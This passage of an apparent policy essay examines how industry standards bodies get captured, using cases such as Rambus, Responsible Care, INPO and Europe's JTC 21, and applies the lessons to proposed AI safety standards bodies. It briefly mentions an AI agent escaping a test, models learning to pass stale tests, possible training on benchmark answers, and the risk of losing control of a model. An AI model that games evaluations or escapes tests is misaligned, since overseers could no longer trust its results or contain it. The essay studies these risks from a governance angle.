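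The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American antitrust law, found that the deception had contributed significantly to Rambus's monopoly power. It ordered Rambus to license the patents at reasonable rates. Mondaq's *Rambus Decision* explains that the FTC did not require free licences because it lacked evidence that JEDEC would have chosen unpatented technology if Rambus had not deceived it.

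The FTC also lost the case because of that gap. It had found that an honest disclosure would have led JEDEC either to adopt a standard without Rambus's patents or to make Rambus promise reasonable and non-discriminatory licences first. Mondaq's *DC Circuit Reverses Federal Trade Commission in Important Standard Setting Case* notes that the FTC never decided which.

In *Rambus Inc. v. F.T.C.* (2008), a unanimous three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled that the FTC had not proved its monopolisation claim against Rambus. If JEDEC would have chosen other technology without the deception, then the deception had shut out competitors, which can be unlawful monopolisation. But if JEDEC would have chosen Rambus's technology anyway, the deception had only let Rambus charge more for a monopoly it would still have had. The FTC had not ruled out this second possibility. The judges did not have to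 find that Rambus had behaved properly, because their reasoning applied even if it had broken JEDEC's rules.

JEDEC's rules were part of the problem. In an earlier case between Rambus and the chip maker Infineon, a different appeals court complained in 2003 of "a staggering lack of defining details" in the disclosure policy. A partial remedy came from Europe in December 2009, when Rambus promised the European Commission that for five years it would charge no royalties for the two older standards and no more than 1.5% for later ones.

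Here, too, the evidence does not show that the memory standard was technically worse. Rambus's inventions may have been the best available, and the harm the FTC had evidence to support was a higher price. An AI standards body could face the same problem if a member proposed a test method or a format for attestation records without disclosing that it held a patent on it.

### Joining without improving

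A standard can also fail because membership barely changes what companies do. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and required its members to commit to codes on matters such as pollution prevention, process safety and emergency planning. Members reported on their own progress, and the association imposed no explicit penalties on those that fell behind.

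*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined which companies joined the chemical industry's self-regulation program and whether members improved faster than other companies. It used data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 chemical plants belonging to some 1,500 companies. The data came from the federal Toxics Release Inventory, to which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. The study weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business, so that large factories did not look dirty merely because of their size.

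Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members, and the estimates suggested they improved more slowly. If members had cut their emissions by 30% while other companies cut theirs by 40%, for example, members and their association could still have truthfully advertised the 30% cut without mentioning the larger one.

The study has two main weaknesses. Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from other companies in ways that the data did not capture. The plants also reported their own emissions, so a member that measured more carefully might have appeared to pollute more.

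Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later tried to account for the first problem. In one 2013 paper, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in another, they estimated that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about two-thirds. This may be because an explosion does great damage to the company itself, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on neighbours. The American association later required members to obtain outside certification.

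An AI standards body might have similar results. Members would have a strong commercial reason to prevent failures that would embarrass them, such as a model leaking customers' data, but less reason to spend money on risks that fall mostly on other people.

### What made peer review work at nuclear plants

The usual counterexample is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Teams that include engineers from other utilities visit each plant about every two years, watch its staff at work and grade the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know about it. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one plant could turn the public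 against all the utilities.

American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% from the early 2000s, while emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much. Every nuclear utility joined, so there is no comparison group like the one King and Lenox had. The government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and changes in ownership gave companies more reason to keep reactors running. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10% improvement in operating performance.

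At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure alone did not fix the management problems. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, closed the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the utility's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left. The company acted on the problem INPO had identified only after the shutdown stopped the plant from earning money.

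Reviewers can also miss things. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The cavity had developed over several years while both INPO and the NRC were inspecting the plant.

AI developers share only some of the conditions that helped INPO:

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | One accident could close every plant | Partly shared: a disaster could bring rules for everyone, but a smaller failure may send customers to rivals |
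| Little competition | Most utilities had local monopolies in the 1980s | Developers compete for the same customers and staff |
| Insurance | A mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers its grades when setting premiums | No comparable insurer, though some companies sell AI cover |
| A regulator behind the scheme | The NRC can close a plant | CAISI, the US testing centre, cannot license or withdraw models |
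| Agreed measures | Operators count shutdowns and radiation doses in the same way | Tests change with each generation of models |

The lack of a regulator is probably the most serious difference. The American government froze Anthropic's models in June, but a developer that ignored SAFA's reviewers could not know whether it would face anything similar. Competition is nearly as important. A utility in Ohio lost nothing by helping a utility in Georgia run a reactor better, whereas an AI developer that shares a safety technique may also reveal how its models work.

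Insurance could be easier to copy. If customers required developers to carry insurance for serious accidents, insurers could make membership and regular reviews a condition of coverage. Insurers would need data on how often such accidents happen and what they cost, but such data are scarce for frontier AI.

### How much influence counts as capture?

AI has no court records yet like those in the Hydrolevel and Allied Tube cases, so much of the evidence comes from people who have watched companies at work. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) reports 17 interviews on AI policy from January and February 2024. The interviewees worked in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not contact anyone then employed by a developer of general-purpose AI.

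They define regulatory capture as a policy that results from industry influence and harms the public interest. Influence alone is not enough, since companies often know things that officials need. By this definition, the steel companies' conduct would count as capture only if keeping plastic conduit out of the code harmed the public.

In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said that industry influences policy through agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. Advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academic research in 10 and the selective release of information in 9. Still, most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. More of them worried about weak rules, or none, than about rules that would keep out new competitors. Only three discussed using policy to affect competition, and one of them doubted that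 regulation could add much of a barrier when training a model might cost a billion dollars.

The interviews do not refute the charge by Cohere's chief executive that the largest labs are forming a cartel, because they took place more than two years before SAFA and the researchers asked mainly about government policy. The researchers found little about standards bodies, though a few interviewees said companies had more money and people to commit to them, and one suggested that some companies might be delaying the work on purpose.

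The sample was small and not random, and the number of people who mentioned a channel does not measure how much it changed a policy. Capture is also hard to judge because the interviewees gave 14 goals for AI regulation, including innovation, privacy and preventing harm. One interviewee might call a standard captured while another considers it a sensible compromise.

### Who writes Europe's AI standards?

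The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and leaves much of the detail to standards. A company that follows these "harmonised" standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards.

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, compiled its own from LinkedIn and other online sources. Its report, *Bias baked in*, lists 143 people who said they were members or whom others described as members. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, but Microsoft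 and IBM had four current employees each.

The group quotes a reply from the European Commission, not the companies. The Commission acknowledged that industry was in the majority but called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added that civil society clearly had more experts on this committee than in other areas of product safety.

The count is useful but rough. The Commission mentioned more than 200 experts. If there were exactly 200, the 57 missing from the count could put the true share of companies and consultancies anywhere between 39% and 67.5%. *European standardization in flux*, a later study by Hennessy and Mügge, cites more than 1,000 participating experts, in which case the sample covers less than 15% of them. Consultants can also win business by advertising their role, while civil servants gain less from doing so. This is an obvious reason to expect bias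 in who listed their membership online, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw none.

The number of participants at a meeting is also a poor guide to power, because national delegations hold the votes on draft standards. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several delegations. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who made nearly identical points and turned out to have the same line manager. Corporate Europe Observatory found that people who worked for Microsoft regularly headed at least three delegations. A head of delegation must present the national committee's agreed position but can influence how the committee reaches it. Companies can hide packing more easily here than the steel companies could, because participants at a JTC 21 meeting hear only a speaker's name and country.

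The best evidence on whether this influence made the standards worse concerns ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI in an organisation. A Microsoft employee edited both this standard and the corresponding European work. According to an anonymous expert who sat on both the European and the international committee, large American companies pushed for Europe to adopt the international standard. The Commission confirmed that it did not fit the AI Act. The standard addresses risks to the organisation, while the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights. For a hiring tool, a risk to the organisation might be losing a contract, while a risk to people's rights would be rejecting a qualified applicant because of her sex.

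Adopting the standard unchanged would therefore have weakened the European rules. Members of JTC 21 objected, and the committee agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and changing the rest. The companies' influence led to a dispute that delayed work on quality management by more than a year, but the committee avoided the worse standard.

The wider programme was also late. In November 2025, JTC 21 had 40 standards published or in development, 31 of them meant to become harmonised standards. The standards bodies had missed their August 2025 deadline, and the Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act to 2027 and 2028, according to Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*. The EU adopted a postponement, and The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the duties for high-risk systems would now start in December 2027 and August 2028.

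Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of deliberately delaying the work but offered no direct proof. The task would have been slow anyway. Just Security points to underfunded standards bodies, a shortage of people who understand both AI engineering and law, and companies' interest in keeping specifications loose. Earlier harmonised standards covered things engineers can measure, such as how fast a toy burns. They had never been used to protect fundamental rights, which raises partly political questions such as how much bias is acceptable in a hiring tool.

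The Commission was also trying to influence the standards. Hennessy and Mügge report that the Commission admits it took part in working-group discussions to an exceptional degree, especially on fundamental rights. They warn that such interference could damage the legitimacy of European standard-setting, even though it came from a public body defending the purpose of its own law. Their interviews were off the record, so the details are hard to check.

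The delay leaves companies to decide for themselves what the law requires. If a government agency uses AI to look for benefit fraud and no standard sets an acceptable rate of false accusations, the agency or its supplier will choose one. Just Security expects courts to consult internal documents recording such choices when something goes wrong, so a company's choice could become the standard by default, even if the company never sent anyone to a standards committee.

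### FrontierMath and its undisclosed sponsor

A benchmark can become a standard in practice when companies and journalists use its scores to compare models. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, most of which it kept unpublished so that developers could not train on them. At the time, the best models solved about 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%.

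Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark until the day of that announcement. In January 2025 it acknowledged that its contract had prevented it from saying so earlier, and that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know this. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and that a separate holdout set would allow independent checks. It also admitted that it should have pushed harder to be open with the contributors.

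OpenAI had paid for the test, could see many of the answers and announced its own score. This does not show that OpenAI cheated or that the problems were bad. The public version of o3 solved only about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but that result is not directly comparable with OpenAI's score. The public version differed from the one OpenAI had announced, OpenAI had probably used more computing power in its own test, and Epoch had changed the set of problems.

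A small holdout set might not have settled the question either. With 50 secret problems, a model that can really solve 25% of such problems will get between 7 and 18 right about 95% of the time. A model that can really solve only 15% will also get at least 7 right more than half the time. If training on known answers had raised the second model's public score from 15% to 25%, its holdout result would often have been consistent with the higher score.

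## Which rules keep a shared standard from being captured?

Most rules against capture block only one way of controlling a standard, so a standards body needs several, and each takes time, money or expertise. For example, if Epoch had named OpenAI as its sponsor when it released FrontierMath, readers could have taken the funding into account, but OpenAI would still have had many of the answers.

| Route to control | Rule that closes it | Main cost |
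|---|---|---|
| Filling a committee with allies, as the steel companies did | A cap on any interest group's share of the votes | Fewer seats for people who know frontier models well |
| Hiding a patent until everyone depends on it, as Rambus did | Early disclosure and a promise to license | Some patent holders stay away |
| Writing a standard that works only with one company's software | Two independent implementations before final approval | Extra months of engineering |
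| Changing the terms after others have adopted the standard | An open licence that lets others continue the work | Competing versions |
| Refusing the conformity mark to a competitor | A separate owner for the mark | Another organisation to fund and supervise |
| Settling disputes in private, as the boiler committee did | Published dissents and independent appeals | Slower decisions |
| Leaving a convenient rule in place | Fixed review dates | Repeated work, and a chance to weaken good rules |

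### Counting votes

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, accredits organisations to write American standards. It expects each committee to sort its members into interest groups, such as producers, users and people with a general interest. For safety standards, its benchmark is that no group holds more than a third of the seats. ANSI also normally looks for approval by at least two-thirds of those voting.

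Requiring a two-thirds vote and limiting each group to a third of the seats prevents any one group from blocking a decision alone. If a board has n seats and needs t votes to act, a group can block any decision once it holds n − t + 1 seats. On a 15-seat board that needs 10 votes, six members can block, because only nine others remain. A group limited to a third of the seats has at most five.

Suppose those five seats belong to frontier developers. The other ten belong to three suppliers of cloud computing or chips, four companies that buy or insure AI systems, and three people from universities and civil society. The developers oppose a stricter test of whether models help with cyberattacks, but the other ten members have enough votes to adopt it. Now suppose that one of the cloud companies has invested in a developer and would lose money if the test delayed that developer's next model.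 If that company votes with the developers, the proposal gets nine votes and fails, although no group has exceeded its limit.

The cap must therefore count affiliates, and AI companies have many. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, and court filings from early 2025 put Google's share of Anthropic at about 14%. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Later deals may have changed these stakes, so a standards body should make members declare their holdings every year and whenever those holdings change.

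Google's stake in Anthropic carried no voting rights. A rule that grouped only companies under common control would treat the two as unrelated, even though Google would profit from Anthropic's success. A better rule would group companies linked by any large financial interest, such as a stake above 5%. But if the body treated every chain of investments as one group, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia would have to share five seats, so at least one would lose its vote, though it could still send engineers to the working groups.

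The five developers can also block the stricter test without an ally if one of the ten other members misses the meeting, leaving only nine votes for it. Changing the rule to two-thirds of the votes cast would not help, because nine of 14 votes is only 64%. To prevent this, the body could let members send substitutes, or limit developers and their affiliates to four seats.

Someone also has to fill the seats that developers can't have. Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that any system for governing AI must be representative, transparent and accountable. She cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction. These results suggest that public representatives would often vote differently from developers. Without pay and technical staff of their own, however, those representatives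 would have to rely on the developers' experts to explain what they were voting on.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, avoids formal votes. Participants speak as individuals, and the chair of a working group decides whether the group has dealt with the objections and reached "rough consensus". Recruiting hundreds of people to raise their hands would therefore achieve little. But the chair has a lot of discretion and may work for a company with a stake in the outcome, so participants need a way to challenge the chair's decisions.

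### Patents and working copies

IETF participants must disclose any patents they know about that cover what they or their employer propose. This would have exposed a company that behaved like Rambus if the engineer it sent knew about its patents. A company could get around the rule by sending an engineer who did not know about them.

A promise to license is safer because it binds the company whether or not anyone has searched its files. The World Wide Web Consortium, which writes standards for web pages, requires companies in its working groups to license essential patents free of charge, except those they exclude by a deadline. Other bodies accept a promise of "reasonable and non-discriminatory" royalties, which attracts more patent holders but does not set the price. In 2013 an American judge had to decide a reasonable royalty for Motorola patents that Microsoft used in products such as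 the Xbox. Motorola's terms would have cost Microsoft more than $4 billion a year, but the judge set royalties worth about $1.8 million.

Small royalties can also add up. If ten companies each charged 1% of the price of a $2 million assessment, the assessment would cost another $200,000. Free licences suit a safety test because the body wants as many people as possible to run it. A small security firm whose main asset is one patent might refuse to join on those terms. The body could then pay the firm once for a licence that covers everyone.

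Even a standard without patents can favour the company that wrote it if nobody else can make it work. Before a specification reaches the IETF's highest level, at least two independent implementations must work together and be in wide use. If the specification needs patented technology, the implementers must also show at least two separate, successful uses of the licensing process, which tests whether they can actually get the licences they were promised.

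For an AI standard, two teams could each write test software from the published text and run it on the same model. Suppose that, under the text, a model fails if it completes more than 10% of a set of cyberattack tasks, but the number of attempts isn't specified. The first team allows one attempt at each task, and a model that succeeds in 4% of attempts passes. The second team allows three. If the attempts are independent, the same model completes 1 − 0.96³, or 11.5%, of the tasks and fails. The different results reveal the omission before anyone's product depends on the standard. The comparison would also reveal a test that works properly only with one developer's tools, a problem Anthropic and OpenAI encountered when they tested each other's models.

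Many widely used internet standards never reach the highest level, because companies already use the earlier version and have little reason to do the extra work. An AI standards body should therefore require two independent implementations before a test becomes binding, and check that the teams don't share code or investors.

### The right to continue, and the right to the name

A company that owns a widely used standard can change its terms. In August 2023 HashiCorp put new restrictions on Terraform, a program that companies use to set up cloud servers. The original open licence still covered the earlier version, so users and rival firms kept developing that version under the Linux Foundation. They called it OpenTofu because HashiCorp kept the Terraform name.

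An AI standard would be equally easy to continue if its licence let anyone alter and republish the text, the test software and the marking instructions. Publishing the secret questions would spoil the test, so a neutral custodian could hold a copy and release it to a successor if the original body closed or broke its own rules. But developers who dislike a strict standard could use the same freedom to create a lenient version.

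The standard's name, or conformity mark, would help customers identify products that meet it, so whoever controls the mark has considerable power. American trademark law limits this power somewhat, because the owner of a certification mark can lose it by selling goods that carry the mark or by refusing to certify a product that meets the standard. OpenAI therefore could not own such a mark and use it on its own models. But an association run by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could argue that it sells nothing itself. A stricter charter would give the mark to an organisation whose board the developers do not control. That organisation might disagree with the body that writes the standard, so the two would need a way to resolve disputes before customers received conflicting answers.

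### Dissents, appeals and review dates

If the board adopts a test by ten votes to five, the minority's reasons may be more useful to a customer than the result. ANSI requires committees to show unresolved objections to all their voters, who may then change their votes. An AI standards body could also publish the objections. It would sometimes have to leave out details that would help a developer cheat on the test, and competitors might quote a dissent in their advertising. The body could discourage such quoting by publishing the majority's reply alongside the dissent.

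Appeals should go to people who had no part in the original decision. Hydrolevel's complaint about the boiler code went back to a subcommittee chaired by an executive of its competitor. Appeals should also cover more than procedure. ANSI's appeals mainly concern whether a standards organisation followed due process, and a review limited to that would not have helped the maker of plastic conduit, because the steel companies had technically followed the rules. The standard should normally stay in force during an appeal. Otherwise, a developer could delay a test by half a year by filing three appeals in a row, each lasting 60 days.

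American national standards come up for review at least every five years and expire after ten if nobody renews them. That is far too slow for frontier AI, and Hassabis proposed revising the tests every quarter at first. The rule for what happens when members can't agree matters as much as the schedule. If a test expires unless ten of the board's 15 members renew it, six can abolish it, and if it stays until ten vote to replace it, six can preserve a test that models have learned to pass. The body could keep the old test in force but have an outside panel publish a report on whether it still works.

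### FINRA and PCAOB

Ten members could also repeal any of these rules, including the cap on votes and the appeals procedure. To prevent that, someone outside the body must have the power to refuse the change.

An outside body, the SEC, oversees FINRA, the regulator of American brokers. Most changes to FINRA's rules need SEC approval after a period for public comment, and the SEC can also rewrite the rules itself. It hears appeals from members that FINRA has punished and applicants it has refused to admit, and it can remove FINRA's officers or revoke its registration. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, so they can't avoid its rules by resigning.

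FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, shows why these powers matter. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers in many large Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the dealers had too much influence over the NASD, which had failed to police them. The NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. The SEC was able to correct the capture but had not prevented it, and outsiders noticed the pattern first. Later, both the SEC and FINRA missed Bernard Madoff's fraud.

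The government has more control over the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of listed companies. The SEC appoints and can remove its board members, approves its budget and standards, and can overturn its penalties. Brokers and companies with publicly traded shares have to pay for it. Before the PCAOB existed, the large accounting firms reviewed one another. Deloitte approved Arthur Andersen's quality controls around the time Enron, an Andersen client, collapsed.

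PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These figures overstate the deficiency rate across all audits, since inspectors choose many audits because they look risky. Inspection results also don't measure how many bad audits the system has prevented.

The PCAOB has had two weaknesses that an AI body might share. KPMG hired some of the PCAOB's staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, which let the firm improve the paperwork beforehand. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over staff cheating on training exams. An AI developer that hired a test-writer could gain a similar advantage. The SEC has also repeatedly replaced the PCAOB's leaders, including in 2018, 2021 and 2025, so the board's priorities can change with the administration.

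SAFA's planners have taken FINRA as a model, according to The Straits Times, but the SEC oversees FINRA, and SAFA would reportedly have no government oversight. Under that plan, no public authority would approve SAFA's rules, hear appeals, replace its leaders or oblige a developer to join. An outvoted member or an excluded rival could sue, but a verdict may come too late to save its business, as it did for Hydrolevel.

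### California's proposal

California may give public officials a larger role in setting standards. *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by the state's Government Operations Agency dated 16 November, recommends that the state set baseline standards for AI companies. Companies would have to have their models independently tested during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News. Governor Gavin Newsom presented the recommendations two days later, on 18 November.

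Private assessors would still do most of the checking. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes how licensed independent verification organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. Gillian Hadfield, one of the report's four outside advisers, proposed a similar division of work in a 2019 paper with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic.

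This would stop companies from setting the minimum requirements, but it would give some of that power to the assessors. Suppose the state prohibits models that substantially help beginners make a biological weapon. One assessor might give its test subjects two hours with the model, while another gives them two weeks. Both would apply the same standard, and a developer that could choose would prefer the two-hour test.

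The report suggests that the state consider assigning assessors itself, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state could also revoke the licence of an assessor that lacked independence or expertise. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that they would be hired again.

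CalMatters reports that a surcharge on the fees companies pay to auditors would fund CalCompute, a public computing service. At a hypothetical rate of 10%, a $2 million audit would cost another $200,000, and a more thorough, more expensive audit would incur a larger surcharge. This would discourage thorough audits unless the state also decided how thorough they had to be.

California's standards would also refer to national and international ones. This would save work, but it could turn a private standard into law, as happened when states adopted the boiler code. If California adopted SAFA's standard "as amended", SAFA's members could change the law by changing their own text. The state could avoid this by adopting a dated edition and reviewing each new edition before it took effect.

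To back up the standards, officials would have emergency power to order a developer to halt a model if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order when the danger had passed.

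Newsom's AI safety framework will not be binding unless the legislature passes it. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). The endorsements in that article come from the governor's office, so they are little evidence of how much opposition the plan will face.

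Congress could also override it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level, according to the office of Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan has been reworking the bill to override only state laws less strict than its own. California could then keep any standards stricter than the federal ones.

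### The case for private control

Speed is a good argument for private standards. A group of developers that discovers a flaw in a test could replace the test within days. Congress is much slower. Saxena reports that eleven AI bills cleared a House committee in July but that none had reached the floor by mid-September. Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, called this "a frustratingly slow process".

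Governments are also open to influence. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, but Lau and colleagues report that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied it directly. They also describe criticism of how the Commerce Department handled suspected chip smuggling by a large Nvidia customer. Its agents had investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure, and the episode doesn't show that Nvidia controls the department. But because Commerce also houses CAISI, the government's testing centre, a developer might reasonably worry about letting officials with close ties to another company in the industry control its safety tests.

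The argument about speed applies mainly to the tests. A board's voting limits, patent terms and appeals procedure don't need to change every quarter, so waiting for public approval of changes to them does little harm. Even the tests could change quickly under public supervision. Some FINRA rules take effect as soon as FINRA files them, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. An AI standards body could put a new cyberattack test into use immediately on the same terms.

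Political interference is harder to guard against. Lawmakers could let the public authority reject a standard but not write one, and require it to publish its reasons. They could also give its officials fixed terms that end in different years. These limits would make it harder for a president or governor to take over the body, but also harder to remove a bad official.

### Can competitors agree on safety?

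Antitrust law limits what companies may agree on, even if their standards body has a balanced board. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (*US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, The Indian Express). He wanted developers to be able to coordinate a slower pace of development.

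FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson objected on 15 September. Speaking for himself, he warned that companies seeking both new regulations and an antitrust exemption were asking for protection from competition. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver for such talks.

Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because they were describing different activities. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this as a useful model for sharing model vulnerabilities and incident reports, but not for agreements on release dates or the pace of development. Two labs that tell each other how an agent escaped from a test are probably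 acting legally. If they agree that neither will release a new model before June, they are limiting what customers can buy, and a court might find that unlawful even if their motive was safety.

Other officials, past and present, have also doubted that companies need an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited the labs to discuss specific concerns with him, and the department is reportedly considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, who once held that job, said the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. But guidance would not bind courts or private plaintiffs, and according to Mondaq, "aggressive private litigants" might still sue. That risk is the best reason to want protection in a statute.

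The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards organisations some protection from antitrust suits over their standards work. Courts must weigh the benefits of an organisation's conduct against the harm to competition and can't condemn it automatically. If the organisation notifies the Justice Department and the FTC in time, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses from it, instead of the usual triple damages. For losses like those in the plastic conduit case, that would mean $3.8 million instead of $11.4 million. The law covers writing a standard, interpreting it and checking whether products meet it.

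The 2004 law protects the organisation but not the companies that take part, so Allied Tube would still have owed triple damages. To qualify for protection, an organisation must be open, balance different interests and provide due process, appeals and decisions by consensus. A SAFA run by three developers, with no independent appeals, might not meet these conditions. SAFA therefore has a practical reason to adopt several of the rules against capture. The law would help little with a slowdown, because an agreement to delay products is not obviously standards work.

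Some senators have gone further and tried to include a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The companies may have asked for more since then, because Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, described a "broad exemption" for a coordinated slowdown. Lawmakers and smaller technology firms have questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

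A supervised exception could reduce that danger. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate deliveries of protective equipment, and officials were involved in their meetings. A similar exception for AI could expire after a year, require minutes of every meeting and exclude discussion of prices and customers. Officials could also invite developers outside the group to object before an agreement took effect. These rules would answer part of Ferguson's objection, but a slowdown would still favour the companies already ahead if it stopped others from catching up.

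### How three schemes compare

The table compares SAFA and Appia with California's recommendations and SB 813, the state's existing law on independent verifiers. "Undisclosed" means that the organisers have not made a rule public, though they may have drafted one. "None reported" means that accounts of California's plan describe no such rule.

| Rule | SAFA (planned) | Appia | California (mostly proposed) |
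|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on an interest group's votes | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Different design: officials decide, with advice from groups that include company engineers |
| Affiliates count towards the cap | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | No cap; the state considers assessors' independence from developers |
| Patent disclosure and licensing | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None reported |
| Two independent implementations | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Partly: several assessors may write tests, but no reported duty to compare them |
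| Others may continue the standard | Undisclosed | Partly: free to use, but the right to alter and republish is undisclosed | Partly: state standards would be public, but private ones they cite may not be |
| Separate owner of the conformity mark | Undisclosed | Undecided: the Steering Committee will consider certification schemes | Partly: the state would license assessors, but no mark reported |
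| Published dissents | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None reported |
| Independent appeals | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Partly: courts could review shutdown orders, but SB 813 has no appeal for rejected assessors |
| Fixed review dates | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None reported |
| Public authority that can overrule the body | No, as reported | None disclosed; governments would have an advisory role | Yes, if the legislature agrees |
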